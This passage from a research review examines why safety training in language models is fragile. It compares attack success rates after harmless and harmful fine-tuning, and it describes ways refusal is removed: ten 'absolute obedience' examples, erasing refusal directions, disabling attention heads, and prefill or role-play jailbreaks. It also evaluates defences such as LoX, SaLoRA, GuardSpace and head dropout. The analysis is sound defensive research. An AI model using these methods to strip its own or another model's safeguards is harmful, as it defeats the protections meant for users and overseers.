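| Harmless fine-tuning after richer safety training | Safety lasts longer if the update is also more spread out | Safety lasts longer | Only if the rank stays the same |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Safety fails, but later if it is spread out | Safety fails, spread out or not | Only in the number of examples needed |
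| Erasing one internal direction | Less effect when several carry refusal | Less effect when several carry refusal | No |
| Adversarial prompts | An update with more directions resists more | More varied training resists more | Only if the training data stay the same |
| Retraining on a few refusals | Refusal returns, as few directions need correcting | Refusal returns, as the rule is simple | No |

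### Harmless fine-tuning after light and heavier safety training

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues published one of the most detailed tests of harmless fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, extra safety training that was either light (256 harmful requests paired with refusals) or heavy (about 10,000). They then fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions from Alpaca, with full updates or with rank-32 adapters. The table shows attack success rates.

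| Model and extra safety training | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, light | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, heavier | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, light | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
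| Qwen, heavier | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

The full updates on 100 examples took only 25 training steps. Results were similar with Dolly (another set of everyday instructions) and after safety training with DPO.

These full updates damaged Llama's general abilities as well as its safety. After 100 examples, MMLU scores fell from 66.5% to 52.5% in the lightly trained model and from 63.1% to 47.2% in the heavily trained one, so each lost at least a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples, the scores were close to guessing. The best evidence of shallow safety therefore comes from Qwen, which lost only three to five points on MMLU after 100 examples, and from the LoRA adapters. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the lightly trained Llama model answered 58.8% of harmful requests but lost only two points on MMLU.

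Heavier safety training withstood fine-tuning better than light training. Before fine-tuning, the lightly trained models refused every harmful request in the test, while the original models, without the added safety training, answered 6% or 7% of them. Yet full fine-tuning on 100 examples broke the lightly trained models more thoroughly than the originals. Refusing every test request is evidently a poor predictor of how long a model's safety will last.

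*LoX* (2025) also reports that safety holds up better under fine-tuning when a model has had more safety training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems, a model trained on 22,500 safety examples had an attack success rate of 33%, compared with 15% for one trained on 65,600. More examples could make refusals more confident or more varied, or spread them over more directions, but the results don't distinguish among these explanations.

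LoRA's protective effect doesn't test the causal reading either, because it concerns the rank of the later fine-tuning update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against confusing their use of LoRA for safety training with its use to fine-tune a model that is already safe. The later adapters left MMLU scores almost unchanged after 100 examples, so they may have preserved refusal by changing the model less. Both readings predict that a smaller change does less damage and that the damage grows as training continues.

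These results also cannot test the t⁴ law that Springer and colleagues proposed, because full fine-tuning had done most of its damage by the first measurement.

The content of the fine-tuning data matters as well as its quantity. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on its own answers improved the model's safety after one pass and reduced it only slightly after more training. Fine-tuning therefore breaks refusal only if the new data also moves the model away from its existing behavior.

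Similarity between the safety data and the later fine-tuning data may also matter. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares Llama-2 models that learned to refuse from different subsets of one safety dataset. Attack success was up to 10.33% higher when the subset resembled the later fine-tuning data than when it did not. This held for both harmful and harmless fine-tuning data. The result fits the earlier argument that durability depends on how much inputs overlap rather than on rank.

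### Which model the Fisher results describe

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the concentration of Fisher information described earlier. The top direction held 0.491 of the total for refusals and 0.271 for answers from SciQ, a set of science questions. The shares for the top five directions were closer, at 0.657 and 0.516.

They also estimated a rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science by counting the eigenvalues whose share was above 1/n, where n is the dimension of the matrix. If n were the model's width of 4,096, the shares reported above would imply far more than eight such eigenvalues, so n was probably smaller, such as the number of examples. The two ranks are close, and a difference of three directions seems unlikely to explain why refusal collapsed while science scores fell only moderately.

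A more serious problem is that these figures describe the baseline model, before the researchers added their own safety training. The baseline appears to be the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta's post-training had already taught to refuse most harmful requests. The 256 or 10,000 examples the researchers added later can't have caused concentration that was already there. It could come from Meta's safety training, from pretraining, or from the similar wording of the 100 refusals used in the measurement. Repeating the measurement on the pretrained Llama model would help separate these explanations.

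Guo and colleagues report that the heavier training shrank the largest eigenvalue, but they don't report how it changed the shares or ranks. We therefore don't know whether that training, whose effects lasted better, made refusal more or less concentrated.

The concentration also doesn't match where the later damage occurred. It was highest in the second-to-last layer, where the top direction held 0.718 of the total for refusals. But harmless fine-tuning increased the sensitivity of refusal most in the last layer, where the share was 0.431, below the average for the whole model.

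### The change in the last layers

Harmless fine-tuning increased the sensitivity of refusal 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a model trained on science questions, it increased the sensitivity of science answers in that matrix only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal.

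They tested this by passing the activations from each layer directly through the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens. It gives a score for every next word as if the model had stopped at that layer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose in the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. This is good evidence that some of the refusal signal survived fine-tuning.

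Their next experiment is less informative than it looks. They copied the safe model's activation after the last layer, at the position where the answer begins, into the fine-tuned model. This removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preference for refusal words. They take this as evidence that the last layer is the main cause of the collapse.

But a transformer computes its next word from that one activation, followed only by a normalization step and the output matrix. Replacing it should restore nearly all of the safe model's preference, wherever in the network the damage occurred. The missing 3.1% may just come from small changes in those two steps. Patches in earlier layers are more useful for finding the damage. Their effect increased with depth, but that would also happen if small changes built up throughout the network.

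### Whether the comparison behaviours are equally simple

The symptom reading predicts that other behaviours as simple as refusal will be equally fragile. Guo and colleagues compared refusal with answering SciQ questions and answering questions about news articles from the MUSE-News dataset. They trained separate models on each question-answering task, then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples.

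| Model and task | Original score | After training on the task | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SciQ | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Llama, MUSE-News | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, MUSE-News | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Both abilities survived much better than refusal, but neither is a fair comparison. Correct answers vary by question, so no single rule can produce them. The models could also answer nearly all the SciQ questions before the extra training, so the test mostly measured knowledge from earlier stages. Alpaca also trains models to answer questions, but not to refuse them.

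The news task in Qwen is the only case where the extra training taught the model much. The model gained 7.3 points, then lost 1.5 of them, about a fifth, after harmless fine-tuning. This shows that such fine-tuning doesn't erase everything a model has recently learned. But facts about news articles take far more information to specify than a stock refusal, and they probably occupy more directions, so both readings can explain why the facts lasted.

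Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, provide a closer comparison. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it about 20,000 more people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The model still had the facts, since one pass of training on half of the original questions restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%. Even at the end of the new training, the same retraining brought accuracy back to 96%.

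Those 150 steps apparently broke the habit of retrieving known facts in the right way, a behaviour that is unrelated to safety and probably simple to specify. This supports the symptom reading's prediction. It is also consistent with the causal reading, because the steps changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the original question training. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many directions the behaviour needed.

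The closest comparison for refusal would be another fixed reply to the same requests. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used them on new harmful requests. At the start of training, the two targets produced gradients of similar size in the output matrix. So a stock refusal is about as easy to learn as an arbitrary sentence. But the paper gives no separate figures for how quickly the model forgot the unrelated sentence, which are needed to test the prediction.

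### Recovery from a few examples

Fine-tuning can restore refusals as easily as it removes them. After fine-tuning a model on 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 ordinary examples, they needed 50. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to describe itself as absolutely obedient, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals raised the score to about 99%.

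*Safety at One Shot* showed that a single refusal can be enough to restore safety after harmful training. Zhang, He and colleagues took the gradient from one refusal, kept only its 20 strongest directions in each matrix, and restored safety with a suitably scaled step along those directions. Both readings predict that a low-rank update can recover refusal, so this result doesn't favor either one.

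Rapid recovery suggests that the model kept most of what it needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues offer further evidence by making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without changing the weights, this lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.8% in the lightly trained Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the heavily trained one. They infer that the model still represents harm internally. The result is weak evidence for that, because an answer that opens with an apology will often continue as a refusal whether or not the request is harmful. A better test would begin answers to harmless requests with the same phrase and check whether the model still answers them.

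### Guarding the region that refusal depends on

The cause reading predicts that guarding safety-related weights during fine-tuning will help preserve safety, while the symptom reading predicts that it will do little. In a test on Llama-2, freezing even two thirds of the weights gave almost no protection after fine-tuning on 100 examples, which fits the symptom reading. Other kinds of guard have produced more mixed results.

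*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of SaLoRA, a form of adapter training that keeps the update away from a subspace associated with safety. Training on harmless data with SaLoRA raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 99%. An ordinary adapter also raised it, to 95%, so there was no loss of safety for SaLoRA to prevent. Training on harmful data evidently overcame most of SaLoRA's protection. When 5% of the data consisted of harmful questions with answers, attack success reached 94% to 96% with ordinary adapters and was still 84% for Llama and 88% for Qwen with SaLoRA.

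*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports better results from preserving the geometry of refusal during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on GSM8K with ordinary adapters substantially reduced safety, whereas the guarded models kept much more of it and still did well at mathematics. The guard also helped when the fine-tuning data was harmful. These results count against the prediction that guarding always fails.

The difference may come from what each defence protects. Freezing weights still allows the refusal signal to change, whereas constraining the signal directly blocks many ways of changing it. That result may be compatible with the symptom reading, because preserving the signal is close to preserving the behaviour, however many directions the signal uses.

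Freezing can also work when it covers the right layers. In an experiment with invented biographies, Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% by freezing the model's bottom layers during later training. None of the other methods they compared got above 22%. Even with freezing, the model failed more than half of the questions it had once answered.

### Richer answers to harmful requests

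If simplicity makes refusal fragile, a model that learns to explain why a request is harmful should stay safe longer than one that learns a stock apology. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this on three pretrained models. They trained each on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, and varied only whether the harmful requests were answered with fixed refusals, an existing chat model's replies, or explanations tailored to each request. They then trained the models on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after this second round of training.

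| Model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's replies | Tailored explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations finished safest in every case, but they had also started safest. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points after training on explanations and by 26 after training on fixed refusals, so much of the final advantage was there from the start. The Llama results better support the prediction, with a rise of 26 points for explanations and 38 for fixed refusals.

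A test with GSM8K comes closer to holding rank constant, because both versions of Llama used rank-16 adapters. The refusal rate fell by about three quarters in the version trained on fixed refusals (from 60.6% to 16.2%) and by about half in the version trained on explanations (from 67.7% to 34.2%). This is some of the best evidence for the symptom reading, but it isn't decisive, because two adapters with the same maximum rank can have very different stable ranks, and training on explanations may have used more of the 16 directions.

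The benefit was smaller when the models began equally safe. In a separate experiment, two versions of Mistral trained with DPO both gave harmful answers to less than 0.2% of requests. One had learned from standard preference data, and the other from pairs chosen to favour safe, helpful answers in the model's own style. Later training on ordinary instructions raised the rate of harmful answers to 75.4% for the first model and 71.3% for the second.

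The explanations were also closer to what the models would naturally write. At the start of training, their gradients were about an eighth as large as those from a fixed refusal, so the weights may have needed to change less. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also compared safe answers selected from the same pool for DPO. After later training, 58.6% of answers were harmful when DPO had used the safe answers most likely under the original model, compared with 65.8% when it had used the least likely. Familiar wording may therefore account for part of the benefit. The explanations were also much longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, content and familiarity.

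### Internal directions and adversarial prompts

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) varied the first word of the training refusals, which spread refusal without making it much richer. The stable rank of the matrix of target first words is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is therefore 1 if every refusal opens with the same word, and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings.

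Labunets fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. The versions were compared at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activation changes linked to refusal, and erasing a single refusal direction removed fewer refusals.

Varied openings add no information about which requests to refuse, so this result shows that spreading the signal over several directions can by itself protect against one kind of attack. But both readings predict that erasing one direction will have less effect when the signal is spread over several. Labunets did not test erasing more than one direction, or whether the refusals lasted longer under fine-tuning, where the readings predict different results.

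Neither adapters nor full updates consistently resist adversarial prompts better. In the DPO comparison by Mou and colleagues, the full update to Qwen2.5 7B also did better on a second set of jailbreaks, SG-Bench, which succeeded 1.4% of the time against it and 15.1% against the adapter. This favours the causal reading, unless the adapter had learned less from the same data. With supervised training on refusals, the rate was lower for the adapter (0.9%) than for a full update (2.3%), but the full update also included training on ordinary instructions.

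Richer training appears to help against adversarial prompts too. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used DPO to train three models to prefer safe and helpful answers. All three gave less harmful replies than their standard versions, both when an attacker supplied the opening words of the reply and when the prompt used role-play. The researchers did not measure the rank of the updates, so the improvement may have come with more spread-out weight changes.

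## Experiments that change the strength or spread of the safety update

Attacks show how long safety lasts, but not which property of the safety update made it last. Defences are more useful for that because each one deliberately changes something: how strong the update is, how widely refusal spreads through the model, or where later training can act. If safety then lasts longer and nothing else has changed, whatever the defence changed must matter, but in practice something else nearly always changes too.

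### Making the leading directions stronger

The method in *LoX* (low-rank extrapolation) strengthens a safety update without any further training. It finds the k strongest directions of the update in each matrix and adds them to the model again, multiplied by a constant α:

W = W_before + ΔW + α × (the k strongest directions of ΔW)

To choose k, the researchers deleted all but the strongest directions of the update and found the fewest they could keep while attack success stayed within one percentage point of the full update's. k was 6 for Llama-2 7B, which was trained with DPO on 65,600 examples of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and 3 for their other models. They usually set α to 1.25, which makes the leading directions 2.25 times as strong.

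They then gave the Llama model and its strengthened version the same later training. The table shows attack success rates afterwards.

| Later training | Original safety update | Strengthened update |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Ten examples teaching absolute obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

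The strengthened model learned mathematics almost as well, with an accuracy of 36.5% against 37.1%.

This counts against the claim that a low-rank update makes safety fragile, because the method makes the update more concentrated. Suppose an update has six singular values of 2 and a hundred of 1. Its stable rank is (24 + 100)/4 = 31. Multiplying the six largest by 2.25 raises them to 4.5, and the stable rank falls to (121.5 + 100)/20.25, or about 11. A defender of the claim could reply that concentration still weakens safety, but the extra strength more than made up for it. The experiment can't rule that out, but it does show that safety can last longer without the update being more spread out.

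The most likely explanation is that strengthening the safety update leaves a larger margin above the refusal threshold. In the earlier artificial example, safety training raises a harmful prompt's score from 4 to 6, above the refusal threshold of 5. If later training lowers the score by 2, the model answers. With the safety update 2.25 times as strong, the score starts at 8.5 and falls only to 6.5, so the model still refuses, although the number of directions in the update is the same. A map of attack success around the Llama model's weights fits this explanation. The original model was close to the edge of the safe region, and the strengthened model was further inside, where attack success was low over a wider area.

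But the strengthened model behaved differently even before any later training. Its helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, and some of its sample replies to harmful requests were just "No" or "None". With α at 1.5, many replies no longer made sense. Some of the added robustness may therefore come from a blunter habit of refusing, which would also take longer to train away.

The method sometimes failed. For a Llama model trained on only 22,500 preference examples, strengthening the update raised attack success after the obedience training from 69.3% to 81.3%. It barely helped Mistral models trained on Alpaca, lowering attack success from 80% to 77% in one case and from 69% to 66% in the other. After training on mathematics at the highest learning rate, the strengthened model was no safer than the original.

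### What the ratio of retained safety measures

The researchers designed the method around a different explanation, that fine-tuning counteracts the leading directions of the safety update. To test this, they measured how much of the total weight change lay in those directions before and after later training. If P projects a matrix onto the k strongest output directions of the safety update, the two shares are

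R_align = ‖P ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P (ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

where ΔW_ft is the change from later training. The ratio R_ft/R_align is their measure of how much safety the model has retained. The table gives the results for k = 10, with mathematics as the later training.

| Preference examples | R_align | R_ft | Ratio | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53% |
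| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15% |

The attack success rates are rough. For the smallest dataset, *LoX* reports the rate as 53% alongside these ratios, 47% in another table, and 33% in the main text (the figure quoted in the previous section). Each rate comes from only 100 harmful requests.

A higher ratio mostly goes with safer models, but the ratio can be low even when fine-tuning hasn't damaged the safety directions. Suppose the safety update has size 1, of which 0.4 lies in the leading directions. Later training then adds a change of size 2 that is perpendicular to the whole safety update and stays out of its leading directions. The total change has size √5, or about 2.24, so R_ft is 0.4/2.24 = 0.18 and the ratio is 0.18/0.4 = 0.45. That is about the value for 32,800 examples, although the safety update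 is unchanged. A large change elsewhere could plausibly have lowered the ratio here too, because the mathematics training used a learning rate ten times as high as the safety training.

Dilution could also explain why the ratio rises with the amount of safety data. The model trained on 65,600 examples took about three times as many steps as the one trained on 22,500, so its safety update was probably larger and the same mathematics training would dilute it less. When the researchers strengthened the leading directions, R_ft rose and attack success fell, which they took as evidence that the stronger directions caused the improvement. But R_ft would rise almost automatically, whether or not the model became safer, because enlarging those directions increases their share of the total.

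The values in the R_align column weakly support the causal reading. The square of R_align is roughly the share of the update's squared size in its ten leading directions. That share was lowest, at about 15%, in the model whose safety lasted best. That model also needed six directions per matrix to keep its refusals, while the others needed three. More safety training may have both spread refusal out and strengthened it, and four models are too few to separate the two effects.

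### The same added strength over more directions

One experiment in *LoX* comes close to varying only the spread of the safety update. The researchers strengthened the top 6, 100 or 500 directions of the update, or all of them, and then trained each model on the ten obedience examples. Without strengthening, attack success averaged 84.3% over three runs.

| Directions strengthened | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | α = 1.25 |
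|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.6% | 93.6% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.6% | 7.3% | 37.6% |
| 500 | 69.3% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | not reported |

Strengthening more directions by the same factor also makes a larger total change, so comparing results within a column does not isolate the effect of spread. Two cells in different columns allow a closer comparison because their added changes are nearly equal in size. The top 100 directions hold 0.61 of the update's norm, so adding them once more (α = 1) adds 0.61. The top 500 hold 0.805, so α = 0.75 adds 0.60. Attack success was 7.3% with 100 directions and 49.6% with 500, so spreading about the same amount of extra weight change over five times as many directions gave much less protection.

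This comparison rests on one pair of table cells for one unusually noisy attack, and the table has no smooth trend, since strengthening the top 100 directions further made the model less safe. The directions below the top 100 may also have little to do with refusal, in which case the experiment spread the weight change without spreading refusal. Still, the comparison suggests that a higher-rank safety update gives no protection unless the added directions matter for refusal.

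### Keeping later training away from safety

Other defences leave the safety update alone and restrict what later training can change. They differ in what they protect.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) projects each adapter's update onto a subspace calculated from the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's. It therefore relies on the safety update occupying a distinct subspace, which the results of Ponkshe and colleagues give reason to doubt.

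*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) protects the model's responses to harmful prompts from changes made by the adapter. The researchers ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and found the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. They then placed a fixed matrix after the adapter to remove any part of the adapter's output that lies in those directions. The fixed matrix made the new task harder to learn, so they also gave the adapter different starting weights.

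After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave harmful answers to 24% to 32% of harmful requests with ordinary adapters, about 15% with Safe LoRA and about 4% with SaLoRA. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize harmful prompts from the original model's activations. Its accuracy dropped by more than 10 points on models with ordinary adapters but hardly changed with SaLoRA. The test was fairly easy because the prompts used to define the protected directions came from the same collection as the prompts used to test safety.

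*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* showed that SaLoRA gives much less protection when the new data contain harmful answers. One possible reason is that a SaLoRA adapter can still respond to a harmful prompt by writing in directions that SaLoRA does not remove. Removing 32 directions from a 4,096-dimensional output leaves 4,064, and later layers could turn a signal in any of them into compliance.

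In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced GuardSpace, which restricts the adapter's input rather than its output. They collected the activations X that harmful prompts produce at each layer and built a projection P onto the directions those activations don't use. The adapter's update becomes BAP. Since PX is zero, BAPX is also zero, so the adapter has no effect on those prompts whatever it learns. In practice the cancellation is probably approximate, because the 520 prompts would normally contain more than 4,096 tokens, enough for the activations to reach every direction at least slightly.

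In one experiment, Llama-2-7b-Chat was trained on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, with a varying share of harmful ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 2.4% |

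They also tried SaLoRA, but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other method.

GuardSpace is a better causal test than most defences because its two components can be tested separately. One splits the original weights into directions that matter for harmful prompts and directions that don't, freezes the first group, and starts the adapter from the second. The other projects the adapter's input. Zhang and colleagues tested each alone with 10% harmful data. Protecting the weight directions left unsafe answers at 52.0%, barely below the 56.0% of an ordinary adapter, while the projection cut them to 5.2%. A random projection gave no protection. The weak result for the weight directions agrees with the freezing experiment on Llama-2.

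The projection also protects many more than a few directions, because it covers everything harmful prompts activate. When Zhang and colleagues built it from 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were still unsafe, compared with 4.4% when they used 220. If safety depended on a handful of input directions, 120 prompts should have been enough to find them. The protection did extend to a subject the prompts left out. When the projection was built from prompts about gender, nationality and religion, 0.59% of answers about disability were unsafe, the same as in the original model, compared with 34.4% for an ordinary adapter.

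*RefusalGuard* provides evidence for the opposite view, because it protects only a small subspace. The method keeps the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the activations. Before training, it finds a cone of refusal directions like the cones Wollschläger and colleagues described. During training, it penalizes any part of an edit that falls in the subspace the cone spans. After training on ten harmful examples, attack success was at most 3% in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 67.5% to 75% for ordinary adapters. Models trained with learned edits but no penalty also lost their safety quickly, so the penalty seems to be what helped.

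On its face, this supports the version of the causal reading in which later training breaks safety by moving activations along a few refusal directions. But a penalty that kept the model from learning the ten examples would give the same result, and the protected models did learn less in general. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 67%, compared with 76% with an ordinary adapter. The safety scores are also hard to reconcile. On one set of requests, the protected Gemma model had an attack success rate of 2.9% and refused 97% of the time, yet 35% of its answers were rated at or near the top of the harmfulness scale.

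SaLoRA, GuardSpace, RefusalGuard and Safe LoRA protect a model only if the person fine-tuning it chooses to use them. None of them changes how concentrated the original safety update is, so they provide evidence about how later training damages safety, but only indirect evidence about why the update was vulnerable.

### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, changed the spread of refusal directly. They ranked the attention heads in four chat models by how much each one writes along the refusal direction, then switched off the highest-ranked heads. With 50 of its 1,024 heads off, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave detailed answers to harmful requests it had previously refused. Jailbreak prompts also produced a weaker signal in the top eight heads than plain harmful requests did.

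They then gave the models more safety training with dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random while it learns. At each step on a harmful request, each head had a 50% chance of being off. A model can't rely on a few heads if they are often off. The training data mixed 256 harmful requests and the model's own replies with ordinary instructions, for which all the heads stayed on.

Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers switched off heads. Four jailbreak attacks that had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time now succeeded 0% to 21% of the time, and in most cases 2% or less. The models refused harmless requests about as often as before, and their general abilities changed little.

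This is some of the most direct evidence that spreading refusal makes it more robust, but it compares models with the extra safety training to models without it. Huang and colleagues do not report a version trained on the same data with every attention head on, so the 256 examples themselves could account for part of the gain. Guo and colleagues tested safety training that was just as small, and it was enough to end harmful answers to plain requests.

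Dropout probably makes refusal stronger as well as more spread out. Suppose ten heads each add 0.6 to a refusal score, for a total of 6, and the model refuses above 5. If dropout turns off each head half the time, it also doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. With only three heads left, the total is 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the model answers. Three or fewer heads are left about one time in six. For the model to refuse with three heads, each must contribute more than 0.83, which brings the total with all ten above 8.3. This larger margin could explain the model's resistance to jailbreaks even if spread had no effect of its own.

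All the tests either used prompts or switched off attention heads. Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again to see whether the refusals lasted longer.

### Preference training and explained refusals

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of training the same base models to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the models to copy safe answers. Reasoning-augmented SFT preceded each answer with an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. ORPO, a form of preference training, used pairs of good and bad answers. The table gives the share of prompts that got a harmful answer in two sets of adversarial tests, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the models refused.

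| Model and method | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
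| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the output of individual heads and MLP modules and measured the effect on refusal, to see how widely refusal was distributed across each model. After ORPO, Gemma's refusals depended about equally on all the components they examined. This model also had the best safety scores in the study, which appears to support the view that localized updates cause shallow safety.

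But Gemma's refusals were just as evenly spread after SFT. In both versions the components had effects between 0.24 and 0.47, where 1 means that replacing a component reverses the decision to refuse completely. The SFT version still failed on 31.0% of StrongREJECT prompts, while the other failed on none, so an even spread was not enough to make the model robust to prompts. Nor was it necessary, since training with reasoning gave Gemma a less even pattern, with some modules promoting refusal and others suppressing it, and Gemma still did much better than after SFT. Llama was also safer after training with reasoning than after SFT, although a single MLP module then had an effect of 0.90, far above anything reported for the SFT version.

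The measurement covered only the five layers with the largest effects in each model, so refusal may be spread less evenly across the other layers. Over-refusal can't explain the difference between the two Gemma models, because the SFT version refused slightly more harmless requests.

Differences in training data may explain some of the difference between the SFT and ORPO results, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched. SFT used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts, apparently all from the safety dataset. If so, the ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts. Their training also included examples of harmful answers to avoid, which the SFT training did not.

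The models trained with reasoning are the closest test here of whether explained refusals hold up better than stock ones. The Llama and Gemma versions did much better on StrongREJECT while refusing fewer harmless requests, so they had not simply learned to refuse more. This fits the view that safety is shallow when the behaviour is too simple. But on WildJailbreak the gain was small in two models and absent in the third. The Gemma model also wrote out its reasoning before answering each test prompt, and this extra computation could have improved its results regardless of how training had changed its weights.

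Nguyen and colleagues tested prompts and direct changes to the activations, but not later fine-tuning. The best evidence on explanations and later fine-tuning is still the experiment by Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues in the previous section.

### Whether any study changed spread alone

| Work | What it changed | What else changed | How it tested safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LoX* | Strength of the leading directions | Shorter, less helpful answers | Later fine-tuning |
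| Li and colleagues (SaLoRA) | Output directions open to later adapters | Starting weights of the adapters | Later fine-tuning and some adversarial prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues (GuardSpace) | Later adapters' response to harmful prompts | Starting weights of the adapters | Later fine-tuning |
| *RefusalGuard* | Later edits along refusal directions | How much the model learned | Later fine-tuning |
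| Huang and colleagues | Spread of refusal across heads | Extra safety training, probably a larger margin | Prompts and removal of heads |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Training method | Training data and the answers taught | Prompts and changes to activations |

None of these works both set out to change or compare the spread of refusal and tested later fine-tuning. *LoX* is a partial exception because it reports a matched pair of results, but the weight change it spread may have had little to do with refusal.

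Huang and colleagues came closest to changing the spread of the safety update without changing the behaviour taught, because they trained each model on its own earlier replies. Labunets also came close by varying only the first words of refusals, but tested the result by erasing a single direction. The matched experiment described earlier could be run with little compute by repeating the dropout training on the same 256 requests, with and without dropout, and then fine-tuning both models on everyday instructions, provided that the two models refused with equal confidence.
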